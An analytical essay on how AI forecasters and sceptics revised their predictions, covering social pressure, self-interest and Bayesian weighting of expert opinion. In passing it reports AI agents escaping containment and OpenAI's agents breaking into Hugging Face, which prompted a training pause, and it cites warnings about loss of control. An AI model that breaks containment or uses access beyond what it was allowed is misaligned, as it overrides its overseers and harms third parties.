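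Two of LeCun's more specific claims have failed. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. In talks in 2023 he argued that errors must pile up as a model writes. If each word has a chance *e* of going wrong beyond repair, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at one in a thousand, that is 37% for a thousand words and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand. The algebra is correct, but models learned to go back and correct their mistakes, so most errors can be repaired. Agents now finish tasks that take people many hours, which would be almost impossible if errors piled up as he described. His broader claim about world models remains open.

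Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, seldom gives dates. Her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argues that success at a narrow task is not necessarily a step toward general intelligence, and that words such as "understand" and "learn" lead researchers to overrate their programs. In 2023 she and her colleagues tested people and GPT-4 on visual puzzles, each based on a simple concept such as "inside" or "same". People solved 91% and GPT-4 solved 33%. Her group repeated the test with newer models in 2025, and some matched human accuracy on puzzles presented as text. But when the group asked the models to state the rules they had used, it found that the models relied on superficial shortcuts much more often than people did.

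The gap in scores that she had reported therefore closed in two years, while the weakness she suspected was causing it shrank but did not disappear. Her objection helps researchers decide what to measure next. But she named no date, so her timing can't be proved wrong, and her record doesn't count as a forecasting success.

### Sceptics who moved

In 2019 François Chollet created the ARC benchmark, the forerunner of those puzzles. He thought that language models memorised patterns and could not adapt to new problems. For years the scores fit this view, with the best general language models rising only from 0% in 2020 to about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. By August 2025 he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about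 ten years to about five.

Chollet did not concede that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy. He also correctly forecast that it would do badly on his next, harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on that test within a year of the test's release. In March 2026 Chollet's foundation launched a third test, on which the leading models at first scored under 1%. He had said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. New tests check whether that has happened, though they could look like moving the target each time someone hits it.

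The economist Bryan Caplan became less sceptical about AI after testing it on his own labour economics midterm. ChatGPT earned a D in January 2023, and he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would earn A grades on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 took the midterm and scored 73 out of 100, the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades but that GPT-4 was a real advance, and that he now expected to lose a public bet for the first time.

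Caplan conceded what AI could do, but not that it would end the world. In 2017 he had paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists on 1 January 2030. GPT-4's exam result gave Caplan no reason to regret the bet, because the bet was about human survival rather than AI's abilities.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not write papers as good as the best few of 2025 on its own and at a cost comparable to a human expert's. He offered odds of three to one, which make sense for someone at least 75% sure of winning. By early 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He said he had revised his timelines slowly over the year, and he did so months before the results that changed many other people's minds.

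### Later dates and less fear

Besiroglu had lost a bet of his own. In 2022 he and Barnett bet against people with short timelines. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if at most one of a list of events happened by the end of 2025. The list included a very high score on the MATH benchmark, an Olympiad gold medal, a robot that unloads a dishwasher, and a Tesla that rarely makes a major mistake. AI had done the first two by July 2025.

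After MATH scores jumped in mid-2022, Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning his bet to about 50%, but he moved his AGI median by only a few years. He had looked through the problems and found many of them easy, so he mostly changed his opinion of the test. Another forecaster replied that this was no reason for calm, because the previous best score had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model, and better models could probably have solved those problems all along without anyone noticing. In March 2023, the month GPT-4 passed Caplan's exam, Barnett conceded almost three years early. He added that if he won after all, it would probably be on a technicality.

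Barnett became less afraid of AI even as his predicted dates moved earlier. In an October 2023 essay he argued that older warnings were based on the assumption that people could never specify human values precisely enough for a machine. GPT-4 could read a description of an action and judge whether it was acceptable about as well as an ordinary person, so he thought that part of the problem looked much easier than expected. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a clever machine to understand human values, but had doubted that anyone could make it care about them. Barnett's observation is a good answer to the worry about specifying values, but it doesn't address whether a machine would care about them.

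Ege Erdil, who worked with Barnett and Besiroglu at Epoch AI, has moved his forecasts earlier, though he is often described as having long timelines. In a 2023 discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, he expected 99% of fully remote jobs to become automatable in about 40 years. In April 2025 he and Besiroglu told Dwarkesh Patel that they expected this kind of change around 2045 or later. By their rough count, each big new ability, such as fluent language or reasoning, had taken about a thousandfold increase in computing power. Companies could afford perhaps one more such increase by 2030, and AI still lacked several abilities that workers need. They also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much while computing power limited experiments. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is evidence against that last point, though the acceleration it describes has only lasted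 about a year.

Besiroglu and Erdil still expect explosive economic growth, but they are not especially afraid of it. They picture many AI systems gradually joining the economy under existing laws and markets, rather than a single system seizing control. In 2025 they and Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's case differs from those of Hinton and Bengio, who each became more hopeful about a particular remedy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a machine far more capable than people could plausibly destroy humanity by default, since almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference. He compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building such a machine to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone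 alive now will die of age or disease without some great medical advance, which superintelligence might provide.

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people would live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence is developed and goes well, and everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy young adult, they could expect about 1,400. If developing it has a chance *p* of killing everyone, the average becomes (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any *p* below 97%. Waiting still makes sense while safety research is lowering *p* quickly, and under many assumptions Bostrom recommends developing superintelligence rapidly, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

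He has changed his emphasis more than his estimate of the risk. He has not said that the danger is small, and he had already argued in a section of *Superintelligence* that concern for existing people favours speed. The calculation counts only people who already exist. If it also counted the generations that extinction would prevent, a small reduction in *p* could justify a long delay.

### Defences after a failed forecast

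The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, spent almost two decades collecting predictions from 284 political and economic experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he listed the defences they gave when a confident forecast failed. Some said they were right but early. Others said the event had nearly happened, as when Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting to leave Canada in 1995. Others said the conditions for their forecast had not been met. Experts who had been wrong found these defences much more convincing than experts who had been right did. Any of the defences may be true in a given case, but people whose forecasts succeed rarely say they nearly failed. Barnett, who expected to win only on a technicality, if at all, is an exception.

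People who expect AI soon usually defend missed forecasts as "right but early", as Hinton does about radiologists. A fair check is to compare how late a forecast was with how far ahead it looked. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast by Aidan McLaughlin that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. An AI did so in September 2026, about nine months late. Musk's promise of Tesla robotaxis was a much worse miss. Marcus recalls in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* that Musk said in 2019 they would arrive the following year. In mid-2026, Brooks observed that they still had a human driver on board or in a car behind.

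Sceptics can also be too early. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out". Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. If the crash he expects comes in 2027, he will have been right but early, as McLaughlin was.

Dario Amodei came close to the "nearly happened" defence in October 2025. His forecast that AI would write 90% of code had missed its deadline, but he said it was already true inside Anthropic and some other companies. Brooks had a similar excuse for his missed date for space tourism, because one company changed its plans after NASA reopened a contract. He mentioned this but still scored himself as too optimistic.

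The defence about conditions is the hardest to judge, because a forecaster can add conditions afterwards. Marcus discounts the Riemann proof because a talented person guided the machine. That objection would be fair if Schmidt had predicted that AI would work alone, but his forecast is not known to have included that condition. The AI Futures Project at least said in advance that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown, but its members could still blame any delay on even a mild government restriction.

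Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about a related habit among sceptics. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Problems. Now that both have happened, he says, some people claim that nobody ever doubted they would, and name a new achievement that would really impress them.

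### One set of results, two forecasts

Aaronson also takes one side in a clear disagreement about what AI will do next. In October 2026, in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discussed the 372 papers of results that OpenAI had just released. He knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but thought that people who harped on this did not understand mathematical progress. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

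The refutation did not settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Almost all experts, including Aaronson, think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. After a run of AI results in complexity theory, Aaronson wrote in a blog post on 25 November that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another leading complexity theorist, had followed the same results, but in December he repeated an old prediction in "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown" that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine". He saw no good approach to one.

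Each of them has a reasonable case. A new algorithm for 3-SAT shows that AI can find things that experts thought did not exist. But proving that P differs from NP is a different kind of task, because it requires showing that no fast algorithm for 3-SAT can exist. A surprising new algorithm may also suggest that experts understand the limits of computation less well than they thought.

They may also have responded to the evidence in the same way. Suppose that before the autumn Aaronson thought there was a 20% chance of a proof within 25 years and Fortnow thought there was a 2% chance, and that both thought the new results were four times as likely if such a proof was coming as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, Aaronson's estimate would rise to 50% and Fortnow's to about 8%. It would then be right for Aaronson to say that something had changed and for Fortnow to repeat his prediction.

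## Evidence for social pressure and self-interest

Forecasters rarely say they changed their minds because of other people, though Eli Lifland thinks he moved his date partly because of the people around him. Yet most of the changes between 2023 and 2026 came in clusters, among people who read one another and often worked together. Other people can affect a forecast, or the version of it that someone makes public, in four ways, and each should leave different signs.

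| Influence | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from informed peers | Someone treats a colleague's opinion as evidence | They follow whoever knows more, inside or outside their group, and keep the view after losing touch |
| Conforming to a group | Someone drifts toward the opinions they hear every day | The view changes when they join and fades when they leave |
| Hiding a view | Someone says less than they believe, for fear of ridicule or a damaged career | Private and public answers differ, and many people speak up at once when it feels safe |
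| Stating a view that pays | Someone says what brings in money or attention | The statement changes with the audience, or stops when acting on it would cost something |

### Views that people keep to themselves

In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for expressing, under public pressure, a preference that differs from one's private one. People who do this usually have to hide what they know as well, since someone who pretends not to be worried can't explain their reasons for worrying. Their colleagues never hear those reasons, so pressure on what people say can eventually affect what others believe.

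The opinions people express in public can change quickly while their private opinions stay the same. Suppose ten researchers all privately think AI is dangerous. The first will say so regardless, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. Now suppose the second researcher is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues instead of one. Only the first speaks, so the group looks unconcerned, even though all ten still privately think AI is dangerous.

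Some well-known researchers held back their concerns about AI before 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, says he avoided thinking about the risks. In The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, who heads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that many people in AI privately had such concerns, and that even insiders wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". He was promoting a public statement at the time, so records from before the campaign are better evidence.

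In AI Impacts surveys since 2016, the median researcher had given extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, while few researchers said so in public. A passage quoted in the discussion of the spring 2023 essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* called the level of concern researchers expressed in public "wildly out of step" with a survey in which half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

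The commenter who quoted the passage warned against inferring too much from the survey. A researcher may write 10% on a form because an argument seems to lead there, without believing it firmly enough to act on it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that the scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. When the University College London team asked, "What worries you most about AI?", Karanam reported that most answers were about things other than extinction. Anyone hiding a fear of extinction from colleagues could have mentioned it there. Concealment probably explains part of the silence before 2023, but many researchers may have thought other problems were more pressing.

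### What the May 2023 statement changed

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people would know others were worried and know that everyone else knew it too. They published the first names together so that nobody had to speak first. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

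If the statement had changed researchers' opinions, their private estimates of the risk should have risen afterwards. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was about 5% both times. In 2022 about half put the chance at 10% or more, and in 2023 between 38% and 51% did, depending on the wording. The estimates stayed roughly the same even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys.

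The statement therefore seems to have made an existing opinion easier to express, while changing few minds about the size of the danger. A modest change is still possible, because so many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10% that the data might not show it. But the same researchers' predicted dates for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, so their private opinions could change when they had reason to.

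Three years later, worry about AI was much more respectable, but some people still preferred not to attach their names to it. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped "establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. On 28 July, when akrolsmir (2026) copied the list to GitHub, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may only have wanted privacy, but they stayed anonymous even though company leaders, including the head of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, had signed by name.

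### Who joins, and whom they then hear

A group can hold unusual opinions even if no one in it has changed their mind. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 expect AGI within ten years. A safety organisation attracts ten of those 100 and nine of the other 900. More than half its staff now expect AGI within ten years, compared with a tenth of the field, only because of who joined. Someone who joins later then hears the minority view from most of their colleagues.

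Joe Carlsmith followed such a path. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls joining the grant-maker in 2019 to investigate hypotheses that a colleague summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model. Both organisations attract people who take those hypotheses seriously. But Carlsmith had published an estimate of the risk, and then raised it, before he went to work for an AI company, so the new job can't have caused that change. He also discloses, as company employees writing personal essays seldom do, that he showed the essay to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

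Researchers have measured differences between groups, but the measurements rarely show what caused them. In the corrected data on early predictions, people working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. The least worried experts knew the least about the ideas safety researchers use. Learning about those ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about them.

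The person who runs a survey may affect the answers. A 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk produced much higher estimates of the risk than an earlier poll of specialists at a 2008 conference. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, its organiser, Rob Bensinger, wondered whether it mattered that he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. One reader suggested that noise, public attribution and knowing that the survey came from Bensinger might each have had a small effect. People in this circle also had expectations about each other's views. Before the results appeared, one reader guessed in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* that the average estimate among MIRI's staff would be about 50%. Such expectations can be wrong, as in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the participants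 most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* also differs by workplace. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, though Google has many times as many employees as Anthropic. All four kinds of influence could explain Anthropic's lead. Its staff see AI automating their own research, work among people who share their worries, and can speak without annoying their chief executive, who also signed. A company near the front of the race may also gain if everyone slows down together. In addition, Anthropic recruits people who are already worried about AI.

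A better test would follow people into a workplace and out again. If conformity or loyalty to an employer shaped their views, those views should shift when they join and shift back after they leave. This happened to a commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of short posts on a discussion forum, who became much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google and slowly returned to his old cynicism after he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, moved his date for AGI to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI, left in 2024, and still held to 2027 at the start of 2025. That suggests he had learned something there and not only adopted his colleagues' views, though he continued to associate with many of the same people afterwards.

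People's own reports of social pressure are of limited use as evidence, because people on different sides each feel that the crowd is against them. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticizes the view that AI companies should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) with no plan for what happens if the race continues. He says older members of the AI safety community now "heap scorn" on preparing for a world without a global pause. Two days later, Decker (2026) wrote in *Three Points About AI Safety* that people in his community severely underrated the point that AI is nowhere close to killing everyone. Eight days after that, Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, described a "sophisticated and worldly position" of worrying about too much regulation, while she thought too little was by far the greater danger. Readers of the forum LessWrong voted Alexander's and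 Grace's essays up by several hundred points each, so neither view can have been very unwelcome there.

### Who gains from which forecast

Company leaders can profit from talk of imminent AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue AI that improves itself. A founder who says such AI is close is also describing what the investors are paying for. Some critics thought warnings of danger could be profitable too. A critic quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the 2023 statement on extinction risk "self-serving hype". Others objected to the licensing bodies that Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) explains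 that these bodies might have given a handful of companies an effective monopoly.

In 2023 and 2024 the heads of most of the largest technology firms, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, played down the danger of human extinction from AI. Elon Musk was the main exception. The warnings came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is evidence against the idea that companies predicted extinction to sell products, since the largest firms had the most to sell. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, so his concern did not originate with the company.

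Self-interest better explains what company leaders decline to do. In March 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign a letter calling for a six-month pause. Two months later, Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement, which committed them to nothing. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for slowing the pace of AI but called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", saying that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious about a deal. Amodei may be right about rival states, but his argument also lets his company continue. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging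 Face. That must have been expensive, though a company in that position had other reasons to stop. Whatever their motives, company leaders have made some of the more accurate forecasts of near-term progress.

Safety researchers and campaigners have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. Their organisations depend on donors who take it seriously, and a researcher who concluded that AI was safe might have to find other work. Even so, when the 2023 study paired sceptics with concerned participants, some of whom were safety researchers, the concerned participants revised their estimates only downward.

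Campaigners for a pause can also argue that theirs used to be the harder career path. According to Alexander, until about 2023 the safety community's conventional wisdom was that a global pause had little chance and that people should prepare to manage without one. Someone who built a career on demanding a pause in those years was ignoring the advice of likely allies and employers, and was probably sincere. That inference is much weaker for people who took up the cause in 2026, when more than a thousand company employees were asking for ways to slow down. Sincerity also doesn't show that the early campaigners were right, since people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief.

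Skeptics can also benefit from their views. Gary Marcus owes much of his public profile to criticising language models, and Yann LeCun now runs a company that builds an alternative to them. But LeCun was already arguing in 2022, well before he founded the company, that models trained on text would fall short, and Marcus has offered to bet $100,000 of his own money, which suggests that he believes what he says. Decker's essay carried an advertisement for Mechanize, the company that aims to automate all work. He disclosed this and promised that his views were independent of it. Readers can't verify that from the essay alone, but they could compare the essay with what he wrote before the sponsorship.

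### When evidence and company arrive together

On 28 September 2026, 22 people published a paper warning that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", compressing years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* lists Hinton and Bengio among them, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they all wrote in a personal capacity. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they considered an explosion far from certain, since shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it.

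Few of the best-known authors were announcing a new opinion. Hinton and Bengio had been warning of AI's dangers since 2023. Pachocki and Clark had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, as had their co-author Dawn Song of Meta. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that early in September Pachocki had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Independent scientists and senior company figures had also signed the same document before, when Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. The paper went further than that statement by describing how an explosion might happen and what governments should do about it. Like the statement, it also let worried people see who else agreed.

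The paper also shows why it is hard to separate evidence from influence. Part of its case rests on Anthropic's figure for the share of research AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months. The outside authors contributed judgement, but the figure came from a company whose co-founder was also an author. The warning could still hurt the companies considerably, because the paper recommends placing auditors inside them and limiting how fast AI's abilities grow. Staff who sign such a proposal are less likely to be repeating sales talk, though strict rules can also protect established firms from new competitors.

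*Pacing the Frontier* poses the same problem. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) links the employees' appeal to the OpenAI security incident of the same month. In their comments, Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace of progress a shock, and Schulman said he wanted to create common knowledge. Most signatories left no comment. An employee who signed in the last days of July had just read about the break-in and could also see colleagues' names on the list. Either might have been enough to prompt a signature, so the signature is about as likely under one explanation as the other and favours neither.

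Changes of view by people outside the AI safety community help somewhat to separate the effects of evidence and social influence. Bryan Caplan, who did not share the community's fears, conceded after GPT-4's exam result that he would probably lose his bet on AI's abilities. Evidence about those abilities explains his change better than social influence does. For people inside the community, the order of events sometimes rules out a stated reason as the original cause. Paul Christiano said in a November 2026 interview that METR's report on Anthropic, published that month, was one reason for his alarm. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) shows that by 10 September he had already said, while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term".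 METR's report may have strengthened his view, but it came too late to have started the change. He may have taken the job because he was alarmed, or the move may have brought him among people who were.

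## How much weight to give an expert's changed view

Someone who can't tell whether an expert changed their mind because of evidence or because of the people around them still has to decide how much weight to give the new view. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two experts contradict each other and a layperson must choose between them.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

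Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can have good reason to trust one expert more than another. A novice has no reliable opinion on the subject and no time to become an expert. A newspaper reader is in this position on learning that Geoffrey Hinton fears superhuman AI within 20 years, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him, calls language models a dead end.

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

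Arguments are of limited help to a novice, because mostly only specialists can check their premises. A novice can still notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other answers none, and infer that the first probably knows more. Fluency is a poor guide, since good debaters and coached witnesses are fluent too. Degrees and prizes show what other experts think of someone's competence, but they can't help a reader choose between two winners of the same award.

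A novice can often find out who pays an expert without understanding the science. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports with non-profit funding and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Researchers competing for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and asking more of them won't reveal the bias.

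Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day could look up and see. Someone who repeatedly makes correct predictions that only specialists could make, and that everyone can later check, must know something about the subject. People can check forecasts of AI test scores in the same way.

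Not everyone thinks this approach can succeed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls for giving up the problem as Goldman posed it. But it also describes the obvious alternative, letting novices work out the issue for themselves, as extremely unpromising.

### What one announcement is worth

Bayes' rule can put numbers on these considerations. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that timelines are short, and then an expert announces that they are. The expert would have a 90% chance of saying this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, perhaps because everyone at the expert's workplace says it. In 100 such cases, timelines are short in 20, and the expert says so in 18 of them. The expert also says so in 48 of the other 80. The expert is therefore right in 18 of 66 announcements, so the reader should raise their estimate only from 20% to 27%.

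A second expert is just as likely to recognise short timelines but has a 0.2 probability of announcing them when timelines are not short. That gives 18 correct announcements and 16 false ones, so the reader should move to 53%. The two experts differ only in how often they raise a false alarm, so when an expert makes a striking claim, it helps to ask how likely they would have been to make it if it were false.

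### Whether numbers count

It seems natural to side with the larger group when experts disagree. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. Let X and Y stand for two experts' belief in a claim H. The strength of their joint testimony is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

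The first bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the second bracket is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen if Y studied the question separately, or examined X's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

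In *When experts disagree* (2007), Coady replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people usually exercise some judgement about whom to rely on. If a careful person checks that a source is reliable before adopting its opinion, their agreement is some evidence that the source is good.

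The philosopher Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, reconciles most of these cases by asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement in advance. Suppose Beth gets five out of six true-or-false questions right and Chad copies her. If he copies blindly, his answers add no evidence. Suppose instead that he checks her work and catches half of her mistakes. Out of 60 questions, Beth gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and Chad corrects five. They agree on 55 answers, of which 50 are right, so their agreement raises confidence in an answer from 83% to 91%. If Chad had worked independently and been as accurate as Beth, their agreement would have raised it to 96%.

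Zach Barnett's test also applies to people who have never met. He imagines one person who judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and millions who judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the first person says female and the millions say male, the two answers are equally likely, because the millions were certain to agree with each other. Many AI forecasters extend the same METR trend in time horizons, so their agreement mostly shows that they used the same graph, even if they work on different continents.

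Agreement between experts usually falls somewhere between copying and full independence. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived how much a group of *n* equally good experts is worth when each pair's forecasts have the same correlation ρ, once the truth is fixed:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The result is the number of independent experts who would be equally informative. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.6 are as informative as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. A thousand would count for less than 1.7, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for numerical estimates and described them as "remarkably low".

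One expert with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 raises the reader's probability of short timelines from 20% to 53%. If ten such experts were independent and all agreed, the odds in favour of short timelines would be about 850,000 to one. If their correlation is 0.6, the corrected probability is only about 72%. The 0.6 is an illustration. As Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI is a single event that has not happened, so nobody can yet measure how correlated experts' errors about its date are.

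### Combining forecasts

A reader may prefer to average several experts' forecasts instead of choosing one. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, the simple average does surprisingly well. It helps most when the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth, and it doesn't remove a bias that a whole field of experts shares. If one expert says 2030, another says 2040 and the right answer is 2034, they miss by four and six years, and their average misses by one. If the right answer is 2050, they miss by 20 and 10 years, and their average misses by 15, the same as their average error.

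*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods of combining forecasts that work for any group, such as averages and prediction markets, from weighted averages that require data on each person's past performance. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) offers something in between, a formula with one parameter that can push the group's average closer to 0% or 100%. This makes sense when each expert holds a different piece of the evidence, because together they know more than any of them does alone, but much less sense when they have all read the same report.

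In one of Kahn's examples, the prior odds are even and two slightly overconfident experts give an event probabilities of 70% and 80%. The combined forecast should be 76% if their correlation is 0.95, but 88% if they are independent. Kahn also simulated groups of ten experts. A method that assumed independence worked well when the experts were independent, but its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts grew. Simple averaging did worse than Kahn's method at low correlations and equally well at 0.5. AI experts share so much of their evidence that a simple average of their probabilities would probably do nearly as well as Kahn's method.

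### People who revise often, in small steps

When a forecaster has no long record, how they revise their forecasts may be informative. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, in the project that identified the first superforecasters. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured how the person revised their forecasts in one half, and scored their accuracy in the other.

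People who revised often and in small steps scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who revised rarely and in large steps scored about as much worse. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 points between them. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, made about five and moved by 11 points at a time. People who re-entered the same number did slightly worse than others. Past accuracy was the best predictor of future accuracy, but how people revised also helped to predict it.

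This does not mean people should deliberately make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if everyone had moved 30% less, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Moving 20% to 30% more would have improved it by about 0.3%. Forecasters who took small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but improved as the question went on. They also logged in more, read more of the linked news and knew more about politics to begin with.

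Half of these questions closed within 81 days, while an AI timeline may take decades to settle. Forecasters could also learn from their scores, which nobody can yet do for AGI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which publish a few highly informative results. News about AI can arrive in the same way, so someone who moved their forecast by two points after METR's November report on Anthropic may have been slow to update rather than skilful.

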